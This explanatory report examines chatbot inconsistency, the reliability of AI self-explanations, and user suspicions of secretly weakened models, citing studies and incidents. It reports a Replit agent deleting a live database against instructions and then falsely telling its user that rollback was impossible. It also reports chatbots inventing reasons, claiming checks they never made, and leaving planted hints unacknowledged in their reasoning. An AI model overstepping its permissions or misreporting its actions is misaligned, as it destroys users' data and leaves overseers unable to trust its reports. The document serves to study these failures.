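The study looked at nonsense from an old model, and a fluent contradiction may be less frightening. But the study shows how one odd reply can lead someone to a theory about the whole system. The experienced users' theory is safer, though "error" isn't quite the right word for sampling either, because it suggests a fault that somebody could repair, and a provider that uses sampling has chosen to let answers vary.

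A chatbot's apologies may keep people using it without giving them a better theory of why it contradicts itself. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates exchanged with ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2024. ChatGPT's apologies were a better predictor of a student returning the next week than any kind of completed task. The researchers attribute this to the satisfaction of seeing a failed exchange repaired. However, most apologies appear only after a student cares enough to point out a mistake, so they may partly reflect existing interest.

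### Contradictions that people overlook

Users can form a theory about a contradiction only if they notice it. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT in June 2024. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of those the participant ended up agreeing with it. Those who noticed a contradiction often investigated. One man saw ChatGPT date Tesla's first car to 2008 and then to 2006, asked three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer. Another participant said that because ChatGPT didn't answer simple questions consistently, "I don't trust it as much."

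The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, whose replies the researchers had prepared. Theta was right half the time, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. Its replies came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources, and each person saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

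| What Theta provided | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources without an explanation increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong and provided sources, people who opened one got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. But the people who opened one may have been more careful to begin with.

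The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, which is why agreement with wrong answers was so high when no explanation was given. The percentages would probably be lower for ordinary questions.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, Theta said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which would put the share at roughly half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't.

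Contradictions made people more cautious, but about seven in ten still accepted an answer that the same paragraph contradicted. A contradiction between two conversations should be even harder to notice, because the user has to remember or find the first answer. This comparison is less reliable than the rest of the experiment because the researchers didn't assign contradictions at random, and the three questions involved may have differed from the others in some other way. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would make people reject a right answer.

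### Whether randomness is an excuse

A user who has acted on a wrong answer may object that randomness does not excuse the provider, which chose to use sampling. Rolling dice would not excuse a pharmacist for giving different advice on different days.

The objection is right about responsibility. Lin cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held an airline liable for its chatbot's misinformation and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. By the same reasoning, a provider or business would be responsible for a bad answer, however unlikely it was. Sampling explains how a contradiction arose, which helps a user decide whether to suspect deceit, but it doesn't make the wrong answer acceptable.

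Turning sampling off would help less than the objection assumes. A model that gives "yes" a 70% probability would then answer "yes" nearly every time. If the correct answer was "no", it would be wrong nearly every time instead of 70% of the time, and users would lose the contradiction that might have warned them. Hydari and Iqbal add that always choosing the most likely token can make text repetitive. Removing the rounding differences as well slows the model down. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical, but in a separate speed test, a batch of work that normally took 26 seconds took 42 seconds even after improvements.

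For a product that issues refunds or changes records, consistency may be worth that trade-off. Hydari and Iqbal recommend checking such actions before the product carries them out, and measuring how a system behaves over many runs instead of judging it by one. Providers can test far more runs than any user can, so they are better placed to know which questions produce contradictory answers.

### Repeated answers as a measure of uncertainty

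The randomness can still be useful to users. If a chatbot gives different answers to the same question in several new conversations, the model probably has no strongly favoured answer, and the user should look it up. Only differences in meaning count, so "Queens" and "New York City" would not be a warning.

The conversations also have to be separate. In a single conversation, the model receives its earlier answer along with the repeated question, so the first "yes" may lead to the second. Such repetition can still make people more confident. In Kim and colleagues' first study, people's reasons for feeling surer included seeing ChatGPT give the same answer several times.

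A few matching answers are limited evidence that a model is consistent. A model that gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time will give five matching answers about one time in six. It takes nine answers to bring the chance that they all match below 5% (0.7⁹ + 0.3⁹ ≈ 0.04). Most people won't ask nine times about a hedge, but even two or three tries may reveal a disagreement.

A product could repeat the question itself and show the answers together. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw inconsistent answers thought the AI less capable but understood the information better. A provider worried about its product's reputation may therefore prefer to show only one answer, even if several would help the user more.

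Getting the same answer many times doesn't show that it is true. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) records whether a model repeats its answer to a multiple-choice question separately from whether the answer is correct. A model that has learned a common mistake may repeat it in every conversation. Taking the majority of five answers makes an error more likely when the model's more likely answer is false, since a model that is wrong 70% of the time will produce a wrong majority 84% of the time. If the teacher's chatbot had called laurel harmless in nine new conversations, she would have learned that the model strongly favoured that answer, but she would still have needed to check it in a reliable guide to poisonous plants.

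## Asking the chatbot why it did something

The teacher could also ask the chatbot why it called laurel harmless. A chatbot's reply to this kind of question is a self-explanation.

The model writes a self-explanation afterwards, in the same way as any other reply, though it can read like a record of what happened. A log is a record that software makes at the time, such as the usage records that show Cursor users which model handled a request. A stated policy is the provider's description of what the product should do, which may differ from what it did.

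Some models also write a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this text helps produce the answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four open models and found that a model became much more consistent about refusing or complying when they held its reasoning fixed. But a chain of reasoning can leave out a cause of the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes tests in which researchers planted hints about the right answer. Models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

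People who believe a self-explanation are relying on an argument with three premises:

1. The chatbot produced the answer.
2. Whoever produces an answer knows why.
3. The chatbot reports what it knows.

The argument usually works for a colleague, but not always. The review cites experiments published by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, in which people confidently gave reasons that demonstrably had not caused their choices.

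### Did the chatbot produce the answer?

When a classifier blocks a request, a separate program makes the decision, and the model has no record of it unless the product adds a note to the conversation. After a fallback, the question "Why did you refuse?" may go to a different model from the one the user first wrote to.

*The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a companion chatbot may seem to send a good-morning message on its own initiative when a scheduling program has prompted the model to write it. If the user asks why it got in touch, the model could easily reply that it had been thinking of them.

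In August 2025, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. When users asked Grok why, it gave conflicting answers. *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims*, a report by the news agency AFP, lists several of them. Grok attributed the suspension to its statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza, but also to technical bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct, and users flagging incorrect answers. It told an AFP reporter that "Musk and xAI are censoring me." According to NDTV, it also claimed that the suspension had never happened and that a screenshot of it was fake.

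Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and added that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". He had an interest in playing down the story, but Grok's contradictory answers support his second claim. The platform had suspended the account from outside the model, and there was no official explanation for Grok to repeat. One of its answers may have been right, but users couldn't tell which. The censorship answer was also the most likely to appeal to people who already believe that a company is silencing a chatbot's hidden self.

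### Does a model know why it answered?

Suppose the model itself wrote "harmless", without interference from another program. Experiments suggest that models have a little access to the internal processes that generate their answers, though *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that they have none.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this on Claude models by altering their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. For each of 50 words, such as "dust" or "poetry", Lindsey recorded the model's activations and subtracted the average for other words to isolate a pattern for that word. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added one of these patterns to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything.

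At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and identified the word in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injected thought.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the teacher's question. He put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the reply, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word and to give a reason for having thought of it. Claude was using some trace of its earlier state, but the reason was invented.

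Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that success in the injection test shows introspection, because a model might only be noticing that something is odd. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain subject. Two open models that had reproduced Lindsey's result often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when given "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate option, neither model could reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injection. The researchers could not test the version of Claude that Lindsey used, because only Anthropic can alter its activations.

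Some evidence suggests that language models have a real but limited ability to introspect. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies components inside a model that affect whether the model reports a disturbance and where it locates the disturbance.

A chatbot may explain its behavior correctly without looking inward. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses "causal bypass" for a self-report that relies on something correlated with what it describes but causally unrelated to it. If the chatbot tells the teacher that it declined the foxglove question because she mentioned poison, it may have worked this out by rereading her question, as she could have done herself. The explanation could still be right, but one made this way will fail when the cause is not in the text, such as a classifier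 the model has no information about or a random choice of word.

Models are not good at judging their own probabilities either. The review describes a study in which Song and colleagues asked models for judgements about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The teacher would therefore learn more by repeating her question than by asking the chatbot how likely it had been to write "harmless".

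### Does it report what it knows?

A model can fail to report the reason for its answer even when that reason is written in its own reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted instructions in models' reasoning, such as one to leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The planted reasons affected the answers, but the models did not disclose them.

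A model can also explain something that never happened. A writer at the blog AI Weirdness told ChatGPT that it had advised hiring a giraffe as chief executive a month earlier. ChatGPT had given no such advice, but it apologised as though the writer's claim were true.

In the master's thesis *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) calls such replies "performative accountability". Erdal searched almost a million chatbot conversations for ones in which users kept pursuing an error over several messages, found 24 and analysed six closely. In one, ChatGPT gave a user three wrong links to a laptop's support page. When the user complained, it suggested that the link had changed "since I last checked", although according to Erdal it had never checked any link.

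Erdal argues that the chatbot mirrors how a user treats an error. It agreed and apologised when one person told it that a paragraph about a court case was wrong. When that person later asked it to rewrite a paragraph without the mistaken part, it did so without apologising or explaining.

Another example in the thesis is weaker. A user asked whether some broken links were fake websites the chatbot had made, and it replied, "You got me there!" But the user had begun by telling it to play an edgy, self-aware character and to make up answers when it didn't know them, so the confession partly followed those instructions. The conversations also date from 2023 and 2024, and Erdal found them partly by searching for apologies, so they can't show how often this happens.

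The thesis goes too far when it claims that a language model has no memory of why it wrote an earlier reply. Lindsey's "bread" experiment shows that a model can sometimes draw on its earlier internal state while the conversation continues. Erdal's account of the replies still holds, because Claude made up a reason in that experiment too.

### The database that Replit's agent said was gone

In July 2025, a coding agent's explanation of its own actions nearly persuaded Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, to give up on his data. Lemkin was testing a Replit coding agent that can write software and run commands. Fortune (2025) reported that it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite an instruction to change nothing. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted running unauthorised commands, said it had panicked, and called the episode "a catastrophic failure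 on my part".

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that it had said a rollback to an earlier saved state of the project was impossible in this case. He tried one anyway, and it worked.

The agent's statements varied in reliability. Its statement that it had deleted the data was correct, as Replit's chief executive confirmed. Nobody could check whether anything in the model corresponded to panic, a word people often use to excuse a rash act. Its claim about Replit's rollback feature was false.

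The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollbacks as covering database changes, but the guide referred to the development environment, so it may not have shown what would happen to a live database. Trying the rollback answered that question. Lemkin later told Fortune that, with what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's account instead of relying on it.

### Explanations that help to predict answers

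The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They asked 18 models to make decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers did this for 7,000 pairs of cases and measured the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

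gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 70% of the time without an explanation and 79% with one, the error rate falls from 30% to 21%, a gain of 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains from 11% to 37%.

Most of this benefit did not depend on self-knowledge. When the researchers substituted an explanation by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which left roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The drop was consistent across all five families of models, so a model's explanation of its own behavior does seem to contain some information that an unrelated model's explanation lacks.

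Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of the explanations misled all the observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It went straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men.

Explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes diagnoses. Li and colleagues found that models usually justify refusals in ethical terms, which is a reason to be cautious about those explanations too.

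Models can often predict whether they will refuse. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) gave four models 300 requests, along with reworded versions, and asked them to predict whether they would refuse each one. He then sent the same requests in new conversations. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

| Model | All requests | Requests it refused 20–40% of the time | Requests it refused 60–80% of the time |
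|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

The overall figures are high partly because many of the requests were plainly harmless or plainly harmful. In the two less certain groups, always predicting the more common outcome would have been right 60% to 80% of the time, so the models' predictions added little there. GPT-5.2 gave the highest confidence rating to 80% of its wrong predictions, so confidence was not always a useful warning. Gondil also tested only whether models could predict a refusal, which they can often do from how harmful a request looks, without any information about what causes the refusal.

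Training may make self-explanations more accurate. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained models on one-word explanations that were likely to be faithful. The models' explanations improved, and there were signs that the improvement carried over to longer explanations and to tasks outside the training.

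### Questions a chatbot can answer about itself

A chatbot's answers about itself are most reliable when they draw on text it can still read or describe a strong, consistent tendency from its training. They are least reliable when they concern events outside the model or the reasons for its behavior. A chatbot may be able to name its model if the product supplies the name, and OpenAI states that ChatGPT names the active model when asked.

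| Question | What the model has to go on | A better check |
|---|---|---|
| What did I ask you to do earlier? | The conversation, if it still fits in the context window | The transcript |
| Would you help with this plainly dangerous request? | A strong tendency from training | Seldom needed |
| Why did you refuse? | The wording of the request and the reply | Both the original and a changed version, in new conversations |
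| Did a filter block my message? | Nothing, unless the product adds a note | A notice on the screen or a log |
| Why did you contradict yourself? | The two answers, but not the chance involved | The same question in several new conversations |
| Can I undo what you just did? | General knowledge, and any documentation it has read | The product's current documentation, or the undo function itself |

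A user can also ask for a reason she can test. If the chatbot tells the teacher that it refused because of the word "poison", she can send her question with and without that word. She would have no such test if it said only that it was trying to be careful.

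## The suspicion that a model has been secretly weakened

Asking a chatbot about itself is also a poor way to find out whether its provider has made it worse. Users of ChatGPT and Claude have repeatedly complained that a model that impressed them at launch later became careless, forgetful or dull. Many suspect that the company did this deliberately and secretly.

The suspicion can mean any of four things, and the evidence for one may say little about the others.

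| Claim | What would have happened | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Another model answers in place of the one the user expects | ChatGPT's safety router, September 2025 |
| Deliberate limit | The same model answers, but the provider holds it back | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
| Fault | A bug lowers the quality of answers, and nobody intended it | Claude, August and September 2025 |
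| No change | The model is the same, but the user's luck or expectations have changed | None that rules out every possible change |

A user may correctly notice that answers have got worse but misidentify the cause. Whether the change was secret is a separate question, because a provider may announce a policy without marking the answers it affects.

### Two routers in two months

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose among several models for each request, some weaker and cheaper than others. Many users assumed GPT-5 was a single model. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports complaints of degraded performance and suggestions that the company was trying to deceive its customers. OpenAI said it had fixed faulty routing. It also raised usage limits and brought back the older GPT-4o for pro users.

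OpenAI described the router in its launch post, and the system card (the document a company publishes about a model's abilities, tests and safeguards) listed the different versions. But knowing that a router exists isn't enough for a user to tell which model wrote a particular answer. A faulty router also makes two of the claims harder to separate, because it can send a hard question to a weak model without anyone deciding that it should.

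Experts were also guessing. Jiaxuan You, who studies routing at the University of Illinois, told Goldman he believed that the router sometimes sent parts of one question to different models and joined their replies, which could cause contradictions. He couldn't confirm this, so it was a folk theory in Lin's broad sense. William Falcon, who runs the company Lightning AI, thought people were upset because GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had been a massive jump. Repairing the router would not fix that disappointment.

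The other router was for sensitive conversations. OpenAI announced on 2 September 2025 that it could send some of them to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). By the end of the month, subscribers were accusing the company of secretly switching their models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained in a post that OpenAI had begun testing a system that might change models mid-conversation when the subject was sensitive or emotional (quoted in Willison, 2025). The system worked message by message, and the change was temporary.

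Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users could not turn off the switching between models or clearly tell when it had happened. One complained that the menu for choosing a model was now "basically UI theater".

OpenAI's switching of models mid-conversation is the clearest case of replacement. A person who chose GPT-4o, mentioned a bereavement and found the next reply oddly stiff could have been right that another model wrote it. Whether that model was weaker depends on what the person wanted. OpenAI described the replacement models as designed to handle such conversations with extra care, while Nield called them more conservative.

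ChatGPT could name its active model, but the routing applied to single messages. A user who asked just after a rerouted message might therefore get a reply from the original model, which would correctly give its own name, and conclude that no switch had taken place.

### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Some of the protesters' complaints were about a model OpenAI had openly removed, while others alleged that it was tampering with the one people still had.

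*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical uses. Some people found GPT-5 less creative and less reliable, but others objected mainly to having no choice. "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel," one wrote. Posts that described a loss of choice were more likely to use the language of rights and consent. In the abstract, Lai calls the loss of choice a key catalyst of the protest, but a nine-day observational study can't show that. The posts also came from only 381 accounts.

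Wu collected 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages over a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of these, 57,419 were clear enough to classify. Wu assigned each post at most one main theme. The most common theme, with 15.30% of the classifiable posts, was how OpenAI had responded and whether people could trust it. Another 7.91% were mainly about interventions in the model, such as routing, safety mechanisms and changes to its configuration.

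The second figure probably understates how often people raised the subject, since a post that mentioned routing in passing could fall under another theme. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, classified the posts, and 22.79% fitted none of the themes. The accounts averaged nearly ten posts each, so the shares describe what committed protesters wrote about. They don't show how many ChatGPT users suspected an intervention, or whether the suspicions were correct.

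GPT-4o had also changed while its name stayed the same. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering, so two people who missed "4o" might have missed different versions. Programmers can use dated copies of some OpenAI models to compare them before and after a change. But Wu points out that no dated copy matches the later version of GPT-4o, so people who remember that version as better can no longer check.

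### Faults that looked like a policy

In August and early September 2025, users reported that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic's review, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), confirmed the problem and attributed it to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

The longest-lasting bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and grew worse after 29 August. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic had already reported a 56.5-hour problem with Opus 4 and 4.1, which Willison noted at the time in *Anthropic status* (2025).

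If the Sonnet bug affected requests at random, a user who sent 20 requests would have had a 15% chance of encountering it at least once at the start (1 − 0.992²⁰) and a 97% chance in the worst hour (1 − 0.84²⁰). If it repeatedly affected the same people, most users would have noticed nothing while a few saw bad answers constantly. The two groups could have disagreed about whether Claude had changed even though each described its own experience correctly. InfoQ reported that Anthropic was slow to recognize a fault because the problem first looked like normal variation.

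Anthropic stated in the review that it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load, contradicting a popular theory. By this account, users who blamed cost-cutting had noticed a real decline but misidentified its cause. Anthropic has an interest in denying the theory, but in the same document it admits to a month of faults, which a company that only wanted to look good would not choose to publish.

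The next round of complaints, about Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had more mixed causes. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

| Dates in 2026 | What Anthropic changed | Effect | Claim it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | It lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium | Faster answers that users found less intelligent | Deliberate limit, with a notice |
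| 26 March to 10 April | It meant to clear old reasoning once after a long pause, but a bug cleared it at every turn | Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive | Fault |
| 16 to 20 April | It added an instruction to write less to the system prompt | A 3% drop on one coding test | Deliberate change, unintended harm |

It is hard to say whether the lower default counts as secret weakening. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, so the company knowingly accepted some loss for speed. It explained the change in a message inside the product, and users could reverse it, though most kept the new setting. A later news report still described the changes to Claude Code as quiet. A user who dismissed the message in March may have forgotten it by April, when the answers seem worse.

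The bug that discarded old reasoning is another cause of what people call forgetting. Claude could carry on with a task without the reasoning behind its earlier steps. Anthropic's staff took over a week to find the bug. Two unrelated experiments had hidden it inside the company, and neither staff use nor the company's tests reproduced any of the three problems at first. Because each change reached different users on different dates, the overall effect looked like a vague general decline.

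Some faults are much easier to recognise. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, an investigation of complaints about the company's programming tool, Codex, describes a bug in how the product restricted the model's choice of tokens. The bug could make an answer change language mid-sentence, in one example to Korean. A programmer who sees this happen once has good evidence of a fault. But the bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, too few to explain a widespread feeling that Codex had got worse.

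### The hidden limit on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 review, "We never intentionally degrade our models." Less than seven weeks later, it published a document describing a safeguard that intentionally degraded some answers.

The document was the 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a passage about requests for help with building the most advanced language models, such as work on the systems that train them. Anthropic was worried that recent models could speed up their own development. When safeguards flagged such a request, Fable 5 would still answer, but the company would make the answer less effective by altering the prompt or adjusting how the model worked.

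The user would get no notice, unlike with the visible fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic expected the affected traffic, an estimated 0.03% of the total, to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, and said that most coding work would be unaffected.

Criticism began within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported objections from people who normally disagree about AI safety. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the loss of access for his work "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the argument that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that researchers using AI against cancer or Alzheimer's disease would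 find the model getting "a bit dumb" when they reached the AI part of their work.

Neyshabur's example was a prediction about how widely the safeguard would apply, and Anthropic's estimate implied that it would apply narrowly. Nobody outside the company could easily check either one, because the affected answers weren't marked.

Anthropic changed course on 10 June, the day after the release. It apologised and told Fortune and Wired that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". The company had chosen an invisible safeguard because it could release one sooner, with few mistaken flags. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's developer account as saying that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 from that week. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction itself, but the company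 kept it.

The case shows that a major provider was willing to deliberately weaken answers and leave users unaware of it. It gives less support to the idea that users can detect this. The critics Goldman quotes were reacting to the system card, and she reports no one who had worked out the limit from Fable's answers. Without the card, an engineer who received poor advice about training a model would probably have blamed Fable's ability or the wording of the question.

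Anyone could read in the public policy that Anthropic limited some answers, but users couldn't tell from the screen whether a particular answer was one of them. That uncertainty was greatest for the few people working on advanced models. A nursery-school teacher asking about foxgloves was far outside the policy's stated target, and she had almost no reason from this case to think her answers had been weakened.

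### GPT-6 Astra after its launch week

In September 2026 the same suspicion arose about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within days of its release. The fullest account is *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 快科技 dated 15 September. Its title means that OpenAI is starting to fix the model's *jiangzhi*, a Chinese expression for lowered intelligence. According to the article, users were amazed at first, then began to complain. Chinese-language users reported the worst decline, and many believed that a router was sending them to low-end models. Users elsewhere complained more about failed connections.

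The site blamed a shortage of computing power and mentioned deliberate limits as another possibility. As evidence of a repair, it noted that OpenAI had released a new version of its ChatGPT and Codex app that day, after which some users reported a partial improvement. The article quotes no statement from OpenAI. The update is weak evidence that the company had found a fault in the model, since companies update apps for many reasons, and people who expect an update to help may be more likely to notice better answers.

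The complaint could still have been correct. OpenAI's routing had been faulty and unmarked a year earlier. aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, a less authoritative source, reports that the head of Codex acknowledged in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 had been performing worse for some users. These cases make a fault or a switch plausible, but they don't show that either happened to Astra.

Some users tried to test this suspicion by asking the model to draw a cormorant riding a bicycle or to give the date its knowledge ended. 快科技 recommended a web page that set the model three random challenges and tried to identify it from the replies. The method relies on the tendency of models to favor certain numbers when asked for random ones. These preferences tend to differ between models, so they can help identify which one is replying.

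This is better than asking a chatbot for its name, but three replies are a small sample, and a different system prompt or saved memory might alter the habits. To interpret a result, a user would need to know how often the page misidentifies an unaltered Astra, which the article doesn't report. Even a correct match with a weaker model would show only that the model had been replaced for those replies, not that OpenAI had done it deliberately.

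### How a steady model can seem to decline

The remaining claim, that nothing changed, is the hardest to document because a provider would have to rule out every change to the model and the systems around it. Even so, chance alone will produce many convincing but false signs of decline.

Suppose a chatbot succeeds at 80% of a user's tasks and never changes. In a batch of 20 tasks, she will see 16 successes on average. If she compares two batches, the later one will contain at least three fewer successes about 16% of the time, and at least five fewer about 4% of the time. Someone who makes ten such comparisons, each with two new batches, has a better than 80% chance of finding at least one drop of three or more.

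Among 100,000 users of this unchanging model, about 16,000 would see such a drop when they compared two batches, and about as many would see an equally large rise. People who see a drop have more reason to post about it. A forum could therefore fill with accurate reports of worse results even though the model had not changed.

A lucky start makes disappointment even more likely. A user who gets 19 successes from the first 20 tasks may decide the new model is astonishing. On average, the next 20 tasks will still bring 16 successes, and there is a 59% chance of at least three fewer than in the first 20. This is one way early amazement can turn into complaints within a week.

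Small real declines, on the other hand, are nearly invisible to one person. If the success rate falls from 80% to 75%, the chance of seeing a drop of three or more in 20 tasks rises only from 16% to 28%. A standard formula gives the number of tasks, n, needed in each period to detect a fall from p₁ to p₂:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 80% to 75%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,100 tasks before the suspected change and 1,100 after it.

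| Success rate falls from 80% to | Tasks needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 75% | About 1,100 |
| 70% | About 290 |
| 60% | About 80 |
| 40% | About 20 |

A person working alone can detect a collapse but not a slight decline. Fifty-five users who each recorded 20 tasks before and after a suspected change could together reach 1,100 tasks, provided that those who noticed no decline also sent in their results. A hashtag for complaints mainly attracts users who did notice one.

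The calculation assumes that the tasks are equally hard and that the user can tell success from failure. In ordinary use, both assumptions may be false. People who trust a model often give it harder work, and they may become better at spotting its mistakes. Either change would lower the success rate they observe, even if the model had stayed the same.

Online opinion is no substitute for such a test. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, gathered 668,063 Reddit posts about AI systems and used a language model to classify the attitudes in posts that mentioned a single system. From late 2022 to late 2025, the share of negative posts about OpenAI rose from 27% to 46%, although its models improved greatly. The share for Anthropic fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025, a period that includes the month of faults in Claude.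 These long trends are weak evidence of whether a model was working properly in a given week. Rahimzadeh and colleagues also found that expectations of what would come next and OpenAI's promises shaped discussion of GPT-4o, and no fixed model could keep up with these.

### When the suspicion is reasonable

The documented cases show that not every complaint can be dismissed as imagination. Providers have switched models without indicating it in the answers, missed their own bugs for weeks and, at least once, weakened answers on purpose. This history is a reason to investigate a particular suspicion, but confirming it takes evidence from the product that suits the specific claim.

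The best evidence that a model has been replaced is a model label or an entry in the usage log. A change of tone is weaker evidence, but it is more convincing if it appears whenever a certain subject comes up and disappears when the subject changes, as it would have with the safety router.

A fault is more likely when the symptom is specific and begins suddenly. A reply that switches unexpectedly into Korean is stronger evidence than a feeling that the chatbot has become lazy. Independent reports from several people are useful if they give dates and examples. The provider's status page may also show an incident on the same dates. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) did so for the faults in Claude, but only after users had begun complaining.

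Deliberate limits leave the least evidence in the answers, so the provider's published policies matter more. In June 2026, an engineer building training systems with Fable 5 had much more reason to suspect such limits than someone using it to plan meals. Denials also deserve close reading, since a promise not to reduce quality because of demand does not rule out limits imposed for safety or a new default setting that saves time.

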